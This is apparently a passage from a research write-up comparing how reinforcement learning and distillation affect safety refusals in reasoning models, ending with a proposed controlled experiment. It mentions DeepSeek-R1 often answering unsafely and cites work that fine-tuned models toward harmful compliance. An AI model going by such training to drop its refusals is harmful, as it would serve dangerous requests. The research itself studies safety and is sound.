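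RLVR on maths offers no such reward. GPT-OSS-20B and the distills therefore differ in more than whether they learned by reinforcement learning or imitation. They also differ in size and family.

Two other models make it less likely that reinforcement learning alone explains better refusal. Qwen3-8B refuses well without any reinforcement learning of its own, while DeepSeek-R1 often answered unsafely despite reinforcement learning with a safety reward. Including good examples of refusal in training, or rewarding it, seems to matter at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

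### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment appears to take one safety-tuned parent model, train copies of it on ordinary reasoning problems by reinforcement learning and by distillation, and compare the refusal directions or probes of the resulting models. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) comes closest. It found that reinforcement learning left harm judgements and internal representations closer to the parent's than supervised fine-tuning did, but the training was deliberately aimed at harmful compliance. Both kinds of model ended up complying, so staying close to the parent internally doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing.

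Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Instruct models on AM-DeepSeek and measured the effects on refusal, which is half of the necessary experiment. The other half would be to train copies of the same parent models with RLVR on the problems from that dataset whose answers a program can check. The supervised models would need retraining on the same subset.

Researchers should train the RLVR models until they match the supervised ones on held-out reasoning problems, with chains of thought of similar length. Otherwise, the RLVR models might refuse better only because they had learned less. A third set of models, fine-tuned on the parent's own correct solutions, would show whether the benefit comes from on-policy text or from reinforcement learning itself. Researchers should also run each method with several random seeds and record the KL divergence from the parent on maths problems and harmful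 requests.

If the RLVR models still refuse as often as their parents at equal reasoning ability while the supervised models don't, and only the RLVR models keep the strength and behavioural effect of the parent's refusal direction, that would be strong evidence that RLVR changes refusal less. If the models fine-tuned on their own solutions match the RLVR models, the difference probably comes from the source of the training text. If all three kinds of model lose refusals once they habitually think before answering, RLVR probably appeared safer in earlier tests because the RLVR models in those tests had changed so little.
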